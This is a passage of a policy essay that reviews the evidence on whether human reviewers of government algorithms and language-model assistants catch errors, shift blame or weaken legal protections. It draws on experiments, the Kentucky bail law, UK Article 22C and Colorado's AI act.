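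The results nevertheless count against his presumption that human review is ineffective. In Allegheny County, staff noticed many wrong scores without anyone warning them. In Colorado, workers who had the score did at least about as well as the score would have done alone, even on a generous estimate, and they seem to have avoided some of the extra investigations of poor families that using the score alone would have caused. Research on child protection alone would give a lawmaker little reason to presume that reviewers fail.

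But that evidence doesn't establish the opposite presumption. The Allegheny study concerns a software fault, the Colorado comparison with the algorithm alone is imprecise, and the Northampton result mainly concerns whether a score helps supervisors. Similar tools had much less effect in the western county and Douglas County. A county that bought the same software because of the Colorado trial would still not know which of these offices its own would resemble.

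Even if Green is wrong to be pessimistic about reviewers in this field, his rule that the agency must supply the proof can still be justified, because the agency is the one able to run a trial. But the rule would have to allow pilots, since Colorado's workers had to use the score on real families for 17 months before anyone could know whether it helped.

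## Whether training, explanations and better design make reviewers effective

Child protection teams in one Colorado county used a risk score well, while teams with a similar tool in another mostly ignored it. If such differences come from how an office trains its staff and presents the score, an agency could deliberately produce good oversight, and a law could require the steps that work. The usual proposals are training, explanations, having reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's advice, written reasons for overrides, a second reviewer and more time. Researchers have tested some of these much more than others, and they have seldom run the tests on officials at work.

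### An experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would counteract a discriminatory algorithm (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did sums for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

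The researchers then trained algorithms to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it favored men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair algorithm's advice and 477 had the generic algorithm's. The advice included a breakdown of how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers warned those using the generic algorithm that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid all participants according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

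Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory algorithm as the fair one. They followed neither very closely, picking the applicant with the higher overall grade only about 55 percent of the time even when the gap was two steps. But the advice still affected who got the job or loan. Without an algorithm, participants somewhat favored women. The fair algorithm removed that preference, and the discriminatory one turned it into a preference for men. The discriminatory algorithm also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one didn't reduce bias by nationality.

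In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, and not automation bias. Aversion does not protect against a biased tool, because a reviewer who disregards advice regardless of its quality dilutes its accuracy along with its bias. To remove the bias, she has to reject discriminatory recommendations more often than sound ones.

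The participants didn't choose very good applicants either:

| Who chose | Banking: average repaid on a loan of 100 | Hiring: average sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair algorithm | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| The fair algorithm, followed exactly | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Professionals with the generic algorithm | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The generic algorithm, followed exactly | 119.8 | 64.8 |

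Professionals working alone did no better than random selection, and neither algorithm improved their results. The figures probably overstate how well following the algorithms exactly would work, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 applicants.

### From private hiring to public offices

These participants earned more by choosing productive applicants, and the generic algorithm was more accurate than the fair one by the researchers' measure, so rejecting the generic algorithm's advice could cost them money. A benefits officer applies legal criteria instead and may have to defend the decision on appeal, which could make her more alert to discrimination. The participants also had only the six facts the algorithm used and could not add missing context, so the experiment provides little evidence about a caseworker who has interviewed the claimant.

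The results probably apply better to officials who see only a score and a file, as most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did. Officials work for organizations with targets and guidelines. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants generally saw their job as representing their employer's view, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer instructions on when to override. The experiment also included two safeguards that a government office might well rely on, a warning about bias and a breakdown of each grade, but participants still followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice.

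### The experiments behind Green's article

Green relied on earlier experiments, mostly with people recruited online. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), he and the computer scientist Yiling Chen recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed the workers short profiles of defendants and asked how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Workers who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate their own predictions or the score had been. The score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

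Green and Chen (2021) then studied decisions as well as predictions in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They asked 2,140 laypeople to decide either whether to release defendants or whether to approve government home improvement loans. Risk scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but also changed how they weighed risk against other goals. This shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent in the bail task and reduced government aid by 8.3 percent in the loan task.

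The later field studies in Dane County and Allegheny County are more reassuring about race. But they don't show whether a score leads officials to put too much weight on risk, which was Green and Chen's more original finding.

Two other experiments suggested that explanations may not make reviewers more effective. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked online participants to classify product reviews as positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations did not help further, because they made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

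In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked online participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

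### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone.

Combinations of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, than on tasks that involved making a decision, although few of the experiments covered creative work. Explanations made no significant difference overall.

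This is bad news for reviewers whose job is to catch an algorithm's errors, since agencies usually adopt an algorithm hoping it will outperform their staff. But an average across medical images, fake reviews and many other tasks can't predict what will happen in a particular office. The Colorado child protection teams seem to have done at least as well as their score, and they knew about an allegation that the score didn't include.

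### Training

The European AI Act requires agencies to give overseers the necessary training, and an Austrian court counted training in favor of the employment service's algorithm. In the largest experiment on training officials, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that combined a language model with Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

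Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as those with the general course. They also used it more for tasks such as improving and summarizing text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. In a district with the median share of specifically trained judges, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases than the average, and appeals fell slightly. Steering officials toward tasks they can check may prevent more harm than teaching them to be suspicious. But Mehmood and colleagues didn't measure whether the judges caught more of JudgeGPT's errors, and an error that neither side noticed wouldn't affect the appeal rate.

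Training about automation bias has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested such training on a simulated flying task. The training made people less likely to follow bad advice, but no less likely to miss problems the system hadn't flagged.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents findings from a Joint Research Centre experiment, recommends training, guidelines on when to override the AI, and continuous monitoring. The experiment didn't test any of these measures.

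### Explanations that cite evidence

Newer research suggests that the type of explanation matters. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people relied too much on wrong advice when it came with an account of the AI's reasoning. It also cites studies in which people did better when the explanation pointed to evidence they could check.

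They applied this idea to debt collection in Los Angeles, where defendants respond to only 6 percent of cases. If the defendant doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment after checking that the creditor has met more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments and found that 4 percent of the cases had defects serious enough to rule out any judgment. Another tenth should have led to smaller judgments.

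The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that uses a language model to check each requirement. It marks the requirement as satisfied or not and highlights the supporting passage in the file, such as the sentence giving the date of the last payment. To test it, the researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases. Students with the assistant were correct 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 26 percent less time.

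These students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted a few that students working alone avoided. They were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements studied. Students working alone were less accurate than the assistant on all seven, and in the meta-analysis, adding people in that situation usually made results worse. The students' advantage over the assistant wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that citations may help people who are less accurate than the assistant improve its results.

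The method works best when checking an answer is faster than finding it. Anyone can confirm a payment date by looking at the highlighted line. But nothing in a defendant's file shows whether he will come to court next month. A reader can use a citation to confirm that a risk score was based on the right criminal record, but not that the prediction is correct. Explanations of this kind are therefore better suited to eligibility checks than to the risk scores that prompted much of Green's argument. Court staff who have handled hundreds of cases might also use the assistant differently from the participants, who were students.

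### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a judge writes down her own view before she sees a score, the score can't influence that view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to request it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

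The experiment didn't involve officials, and its task, swapping ingredients, has little in common with a bail hearing. The design also requires officials to do all the work they did before the algorithm arrived, because they must reach their own decision first. An agency that bought the algorithm to save time would have a reason to drop the rule or let staff enter a token answer.

### Written reasons and a second reviewer

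Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend letting reviewers justify their overrides, but did not test this. Requiring reasons could help by making a reviewer state what relevant information she has that the algorithm lacks. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A rule that requires reasons only for overrides is different, because it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing and so gives a busy officer a reason to accept advice she doubts. An agency could avoid this imbalance by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the algorithm.

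The AI Act will require two people to confirm some biometric matches, but a second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first misses. If each reviewer independently catches 40 percent of errors, and the agency corrects any error that either one catches, the pair will catch 64 percent. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment on training, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system hadn't flagged.

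Some governments already use two reviewers. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes an oversight unit in the health department of Brazil's Federal District, where the responsible official reviews each AI-generated document and the head of the unit then validates it. The evidence from Brazil covers productivity but not how many mistakes the second check catches.

Using AI as the second reviewer has a similar weakness. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort questions to the British prime minister by topic, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. On 191 of about 1,200 questions, all eight versions agreed with each other but not with the human coders. An agency that treated agreement among the versions as proof that the answer was correct would have sent none of these 191 questions to a person.

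### More time

Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on each default judgment. The law students had up to ten minutes and a checklist that court staff don't normally have. Even without the assistant, they rejected the request in eight of the 11 reviews of cases with a disqualifying defect. The court rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had such defects.

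The unaided students also rejected roughly 35 requests that had no disqualifying defect, which weakens the apparent case for more time. Time and a checklist made them much stricter than the court but not reliably accurate. Students with the assistant caught one more of the 11 and wrongly rejected about half as many valid requests. Whether the students' strictness is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to garnish someone's wages wrongly than to make a debt collector file again.

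Some evidence on the effect of time also comes from officials. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight unemployment insurance adjudicators in Colorado wrote follow-up questions for old claims, without the pressure of a backlog. In 56 percent of comparisons, quality reviewers who didn't know the source of each set preferred the adjudicators' unaided questions to those the agency had originally sent. They preferred the originals in 26 percent. The adjudicators may also have been unusually skilled, or have tried harder because researchers were watching. Neither study varied time alone, so they can't show how much an extra minute helps.

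Reviewers also need a sensible way to use their time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers that the system tended to grade badly. The workshops were meant to produce design ideas and didn't test whether this approach would catch more mistakes.

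### Officials who use language models

A risk score gives an official one number to accept or reject, but a language model can draft the questions to a claimant, the summary of the file and the reasons for the decision, any of which may contain errors. One of the better arguments for keeping a human is that an official can explain a decision to the person affected. Language models complicate this argument because an official who uses a model's draft explanation may sign reasons that played no part in the decision. Worledge and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated reasons don't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer.

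The most direct evidence on whether people catch a language model's mistakes comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was right between 53 and 100 percent of the time.

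Caseworkers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly alone and 70 percent with a chatbot's suggestions. But they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its true accuracy (0.04), and they followed it about as often whether it was good or poor. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut the caseworkers' accuracy by about two-thirds.

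On 35 mostly difficult questions, these caseworkers corrected 19 percent of the chatbot's wrong suggestions but gave wrong answers 27 percent of the time when its suggestion was right. By the arithmetic used for judges' overrides, they would be useful as a safeguard only if the chatbot was wrong in more than about 59 percent of cases. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, however, and they would probably do better with the rulebook open.

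Experiments with government staff have mainly measured productivity. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which AI raised quality by 17 percent and speed by 34 percent, but warns against relying on it for complex analysis. In Colorado, a language model was meant to help adjudicators by suggesting follow-up questions. All eight called it useful, but it didn't detectably improve their questions, and it saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. Their approval would have been a poor guide for an agency deciding whether to buy the model. Magesh and colleagues did find better questions from the two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed.

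Neither the Colorado trial nor the one in Pakistan measured how many of the model's errors officials caught. No published experiment appears to have planted mistakes in a language model's output and counted how many of them government reviewers noticed during their ordinary work. The closest evidence comes from the students in Los Angeles and the nonprofit caseworkers, and it conflicts, perhaps because only the students could check the advice against a cited page.

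The number of outputs that reach a reviewer is also uncertain. Yorke applied one rule to all eight versions of the topic sorter. An answer would go to a person if the model's confidence score fell below 0.99. The versions were about equally accurate, between 68 and 70 percent, but the rule would have sent 0.9 percent of answers for review under one version and 41 percent under another. An agency following the same written policy could therefore need more than 40 times as many reviewers for one version as for another.

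Some plans reverse the usual roles and have AI check the caseworker. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates food stamp decisions in which a language model reads the file after a caseworker has calculated the benefit and flags possible mistakes for another person to review. The simulation assumes that this person will correct 80 percent of the real errors they review, and the projected savings depend on that assumption. The figure may be reasonable, since accepting a correct flag is easier than noticing a wrong one, and the nonprofit caseworkers reached the right answer 73 percent of the time when the chatbot was correct.

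## Whether human oversight laws reassure the public and shift blame

Human review sometimes improves decisions and often doesn't. That makes oversight mandates unreliable, but Green's more serious charge is that they do harm by making flawed algorithms acceptable. The charge combines several claims that need separate evidence:

1. Mandates reassure the public about government algorithms.
2. Mandates lead governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject.
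3. Mandates move blame from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.
4. Mandates remove legal protections that people would have if software decided alone.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might feel reassured about a fraud-scoring tool that the agency would have bought anyway.

### Whether a human reviewer reassures people

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) called the logic of human review "politically reassuring." He worries that lawmakers will assume a person is exercising judgment just because that person is present. He cites experiments on how people come to rely on AI, but no measurements of public opinion. Green likewise relies mainly on what agencies, vendors and courts have said in defense of algorithms.

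The 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite is more direct evidence. It found that people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate when AI was more involved, so giving humans a larger role might restore some legitimacy. But adding a human to review AI's output is different from giving AI a smaller role. Green's claim is also about undeserved trust, and people aren't misled if they trust reviewed decisions more because good reviewers make them better.

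A survey experiment could separate deserved from undeserved trust by varying how well human review works. Suppose researchers describe the same benefits algorithm to four groups of people and ask them to rate its fairness from 0 to 100. The table shows two sets of invented results.

| What the group learns about review | Average rating if a human's presence reassures people | Average rating if good results reassure people |
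|---|---|---|
| No official reviews the decisions | 40 | 40 |
| An official reviews every decision | 60 | 60 |
| An official reviews every decision and corrects half the errors | 62 | 62 |
| An official reviews every decision and corrects almost no errors | 58 | 42 |

An experiment with only the first two groups would show that review adds 20 points, but not why. In the first set of results, people give the algorithm nearly as much credit for useless review as for good review, which is what Green fears. In the second, they assume that review works until they learn otherwise, so an agency could correct the false impression by publishing its reviewers' results.

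Official letters could also reassure people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires organizations to explain an algorithm's role when it contributes to certain decisions against a person. An August draft of the accompanying regulations, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), included sample wording for these explanations. In one example, a student who applied for a full scholarship learns that software was used to award half of the tuition and that "a human reviewer verified the outcome." The sample omits how long the reviewer spent and how often reviewers change such results.

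An organization could test the effect of that sentence by leaving it out of a random half of its letters. If people with good grounds to appeal were less likely to do so when their letter included the sentence, the reassurance would have done measurable harm.

### Whether mandates increase adoption

The trials in courts and child protection offices varied whether officials saw a score, but not whether the law required an official to decide, so they can't show what governments would have done without a mandate. To find that out, researchers would need to follow similar governments over time, some that introduced mandates and some that didn't.

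Suppose agencies in ten states introduce 40 new algorithms in the two years before the states pass mandates and 90 in the two years after. If ten similar states without mandates went from 40 to 80 over the same period, the mandates would account for only about ten of the 50 additional algorithms. Researchers would then need to find out whether those ten were flawed tools that the states would otherwise have rejected, or good ones that they had been too cautious to try.

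Real laws are harder to compare because they seldom contain a review requirement alone. Spatola cites a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, which describes how Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are combining human review with inventories of algorithms, impact assessments and central supervision. If adoption rose or fell after such a law, researchers couldn't easily attribute the change to the review requirement. Plans to adopt algorithms could also lead to the law, since a government that already intends to buy them has more reason to pass one.

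Government offices may adopt some algorithms without deliberately choosing to. Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), a budget analysis for Colorado's lawmakers, notes that many business software products have added generative AI features since the state passed its first AI law in 2024. The state's technology office has been cataloging these products and evaluating their risks. An office can therefore acquire an algorithm through an update to software it already uses, without anyone asking whether human review makes the new feature safe.

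A demanding mandate might discourage adoption. Colorado's act defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than any of the seven documents Green found that used the word "meaningful." The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and training in how to review it, must consider the available primary evidence, must understand the main factors behind the output, and must not default to it. An agency that wanted software to save staff time would save much less if every decision needed this review. Green's claim is therefore more plausible for weak mandates, which offer reassurance while adding almost no work, than for mandates in general. There is no good evidence yet that either kind has caused a government to adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected.

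### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, whereas this person protects the technology. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) draws on her work to argue that human involvement meant to protect society can end up protecting a faulty system, which stays in use because a person has taken responsibility for its failures.

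Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways in which human review can fail into five categories:

- The machine produces biased, wrong or unexpected output.
- The workflow gives the reviewer too little power, time or support.
- The interface is confusing or the training inadequate.
- The reviewer is biased, tired, overloaded or afraid to object.
- Outside pressures, such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands, get in the way.

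Only one of the five possible causes involves the reviewer's own shortcomings, and an employer can bring about some of those, such as fatigue and overload. An inquiry limited to what the reviewer did will miss most of the possible causes.

How much blame a reviewer deserves also depends on what the system lets her do. Some reviewers can only approve an output or stop the process, some make the final choice from options the machine has prepared, and others work back and forth with it throughout. Chiodo and colleagues argue that more interaction makes it easier to understand how a decision was made but harder to say who is responsible for it. If a caseworker and a language model revise a benefits decision six times and get it wrong, every step may be on record, yet neither the caseworker nor the vendor clearly caused the mistake.

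This analysis explains how people could blame the wrong person, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The Detroit police chief's defense of facial recognition shows that leaders sometimes blame operators. To learn whether the public accepts such a defense, researchers could describe the same wrongful arrest to several groups and ask them to divide the blame among the officer, the chief and the vendor. The descriptions would have to vary both whether the officer followed the software's advice or rejected it and whether a law required the officer to check it. Without varying the legal requirement, researchers couldn't tell whether it shifted any blame or people would have blamed the officer anyway.

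### Kentucky judges and the protection of a recommendation

A recommendation can also shield an official from blame. Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. A court employee interviewed each defendant and added up points for facts such as missed hearings and pending cases. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The employee then described the case to a judge by phone, often including the risk level, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

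A state law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, and the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, even one as short as "flight risk."

Judges already had access to the risk levels, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. After the recommendations were introduced, lenient decisions, meaning those that didn't require money, rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. This suggests that recommendations affect judges' decisions beyond the information they convey.

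The recommendation may not explain all of that rise, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself had increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Albright also looked at people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a formula to see that these people were low-risk, but the share who got lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

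Albright argues that the algorithm's recommendation shielded judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who is soon arrested again, everyone can see the mistake, whereas needless detention stays hidden. When the algorithm recommends release, the judge risks less by agreeing, because she can point to the legislature that issued the recommendation. Green describes the reverse, in which the human takes the blame for the algorithm.

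The explanation fits the results, but Albright inferred it from the judges' decisions and didn't measure whether they feared blame. Judges may have complied because the recommendation came from a statute, or because the law made leniency the default and overriding it took slightly more effort. Albright does offer anecdotes that support the blame explanation. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later killed, partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment.

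Kentucky's recommendation was also a policy choice. About 90 percent of defendants scored low or moderate, but judges had been granting lenient bail to only 32 percent. If lawmakers had wanted to keep leniency at that level, they would have recommended it for scores below 4 instead of below 14. People who want fewer defendants in jail may welcome a higher cutoff that protects judges from blame for lenient decisions. A legislature could equally use a stricter cutoff to protect judges from blame for detaining people.

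### How protection and blame can coexist

Albright's account and Green's can both be true if officials risk less blame by following a recommendation than by rejecting it. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a score is wrong. She can follow it or do the opposite, and she expects three times as much blame for a mistaken override as for mistakenly following the score. Her expected blame is 0.6 × 1, or 0.6, if she follows the score and 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, if she overrides it. Following is therefore safer for her even though she thinks the score is probably wrong, and overriding would be safer only if she were more than 75 percent sure of the error.

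An oversight mandate could give a caseworker full authority to disagree with an algorithm's score, while the consequences of disagreeing discourage her from using that authority. A person harmed by the decision may then find nobody willing to answer for it, because the caseworker points to the score and the agency says she had the authority to disagree.

But fear of blame can't be the only influence on officials. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, although each release exposed them to the kind of criticism Albright describes. Following a tool doesn't always protect officials either, and it didn't protect the Detroit officers who relied on a false match. Kentucky's judges could point to a public law that recommended a specific decision, whereas a police chief can more easily describe a facial recognition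 match as a lead that officers should have checked.

Lawmakers can also decide who is legally responsible. Under Colorado's act, courts in discrimination lawsuits over covered decisions will divide fault between the developer of an algorithm and the organization that uses it. The act also voids contracts that would make one pay for the other's discrimination, and it states that using an algorithm is no defense. These provisions show that a law can require human review without placing most of the liability on the reviewer, though they can't stop a manager from disciplining a caseworker or a newspaper from naming her.

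### Protections that depend on the absence of a human

In the United Kingdom, a decision with a real human reviewer can carry fewer specific legal safeguards than one without. Samiul Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) explains that, since February 5, 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has covered significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The authority must tell the person affected about the decision and let them respond to it, ask for a human to step in and challenge the result. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if an algorithm materially influenced the outcome.

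Suppose software recommends that a council refuse a family's application for housing support. If an official approves the refusal without reading the file, her involvement isn't meaningful, and the family should have all four safeguards. If she reads the file for half an hour but gives the software's low score too much weight, her involvement probably counts as meaningful. Article 22C then gives the family no right to learn that a score contributed to the refusal, even though it may have determined the outcome.

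This difference exists because the safeguards are meant to make up for the lack of a human, and a human has already reviewed the second family's case. But a reviewer replaces only part of what Article 22C provides. She may never have heard from the family, and they can't point out an error in a score they don't know about. People in the second family's position have fewer protections than they would under full automation, but the 2026 change didn't take these rights away from them, because the older Article 22 restrictions also applied only to solely automated decisions.

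### The duty to inquire

Samiul Huq replies that officials who rely on AI still have duties under general public law. He relies on the *Tameside* case, in which a newly elected English council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools. The education secretary doubted that the council could choose the pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace the schools. But the secretary had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He concluded that the secretary had not informed himself adequately.

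Samiul Huq would apply the same duty to an official who acts on an algorithm's recommendation. The official should inquire into the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable, and should inquire further the more she relies on it. In the housing example, involving a human would not excuse the council from learning about the software. If it refused people largely on the basis of a score, it might have to know how the vendor had tested the system and whether the test involved similar applicants.

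The duty is weaker than it sounds, because courts leave authorities to decide how much to investigate. Under later case law, a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, has suggested closer scrutiny when AI threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more important information about the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision.

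Even if courts accept his argument, it would not replace the safeguards in Article 22C. Those safeguards include a right to information, whereas the duty to inquire mainly helps people who can bring a case to court. To do so, the family would first have to discover that the council had used a score. The duty therefore keeps the authority legally responsible, but much of the practical protection would still be lost.

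### Colorado's presumption about scores that reviewers see

Colorado's act makes it harder for an organization to avoid its duties by adding a reviewer. It covers algorithms that "materially influence" important decisions, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. By contrast, California's new rules for businesses apply only if software makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They don't cover software if a reviewer understands its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

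The Colorado act also allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions about what counts as material influence. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the rule that the attorney general adopted on November 19, 2026. Under this rule, if an organization reviews an algorithm's score, ranking or recommendation about a person before or during a decision, the state presumes that the algorithm's output materially influenced the decision.

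An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise. In the rule's example, a hiring manager interviews the candidates and reads samples of their work, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, although she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review, but she can't if she simply hires the top name on the list.

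An earlier draft of the presumption was narrower and applied only when the output was consistent with the final outcome, according to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. In the adopted version, as Staney describes it, an employer can use a decision that departs from the output as one kind of rebuttal evidence. That evidence may show that a reviewer is independent, but it doesn't show that she makes good decisions. The bail judges who frequently overrode their algorithm could have shown independence this way, although most of them made worse decisions than the algorithm would have.

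The presumption resembles Green's proposal that the law should treat human review as ineffective until an agency proves otherwise, but Green wants proof that reviewers improve decisions, while Colorado requires evidence that a person considered the case independently. An organization that provides this evidence escapes the act's duties to explain the decision and offer a further review. People can therefore still lose specific protections when a reviewer is careful, as in the United Kingdom. The main difference from the United Kingdom is that the organization has to produce the evidence. A person with no access to its records would struggle to prove that a reviewer had relied on the score.

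For covered decisions, the act gives people more than the reassurance of a human signature. The organization must explain a rejection within 30 days, and the rejected person can ask for meaningful human review, though only where this is "commercially reasonable." Staney reports that under the adopted rules, the organization must complete the review within 45 days and can't use AI to help with it. But people can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, normally after giving an organization 60 days to fix the violation. A federal court order has put enforcement on hold while the AI company xAI challenges the law.

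It is also unclear whether the act binds public agencies, because no provision expressly settles the question. The act applies to "a person doing business in Colorado," which fits an employer or a bank better than a welfare office. But the decisions it covers include eligibility for "essential government services and public benefits," and Legislative Council Staff expected that the governor's office might have to help state agencies comply. The sample letters in the August draft come from schools, landlords, lenders, insurers and employers, but not benefits agencies.

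Even if agencies are covered, many of the tools in this debate may not be. The act's list of covered areas doesn't mention policing, bail or sentencing, and child protection investigations don't fit well into any area on the list. An exemption for fraud prevention could exclude software that flags benefit claims. The act also exempts tools that only summarize or organize information for a human reviewer. If a language model left a crucial document out of its summary and an official refused a claim as a result, the official might not have to explain the model's role to the claimant.

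## Whether prior justification has stopped bad algorithms

Colorado will ask organizations for evidence about their reviewers after someone questions a decision, whereas Green wants agencies to produce evidence and win public approval before they use an algorithm. As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted his full proposal, but several have adopted parts of it. Outright refusals are rare in their records, and most of the systems they are known to have dropped were already in use.

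### Canada's impact assessment

Under Canada's directive on automated decision-making, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before it puts a system into production. It must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada. The answers set the system's impact level, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt.

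A department whose system reaches a high level must do more before launch, but no score on the questionnaire counts as a failure or requires the department to stop. The public has no vote on the results.

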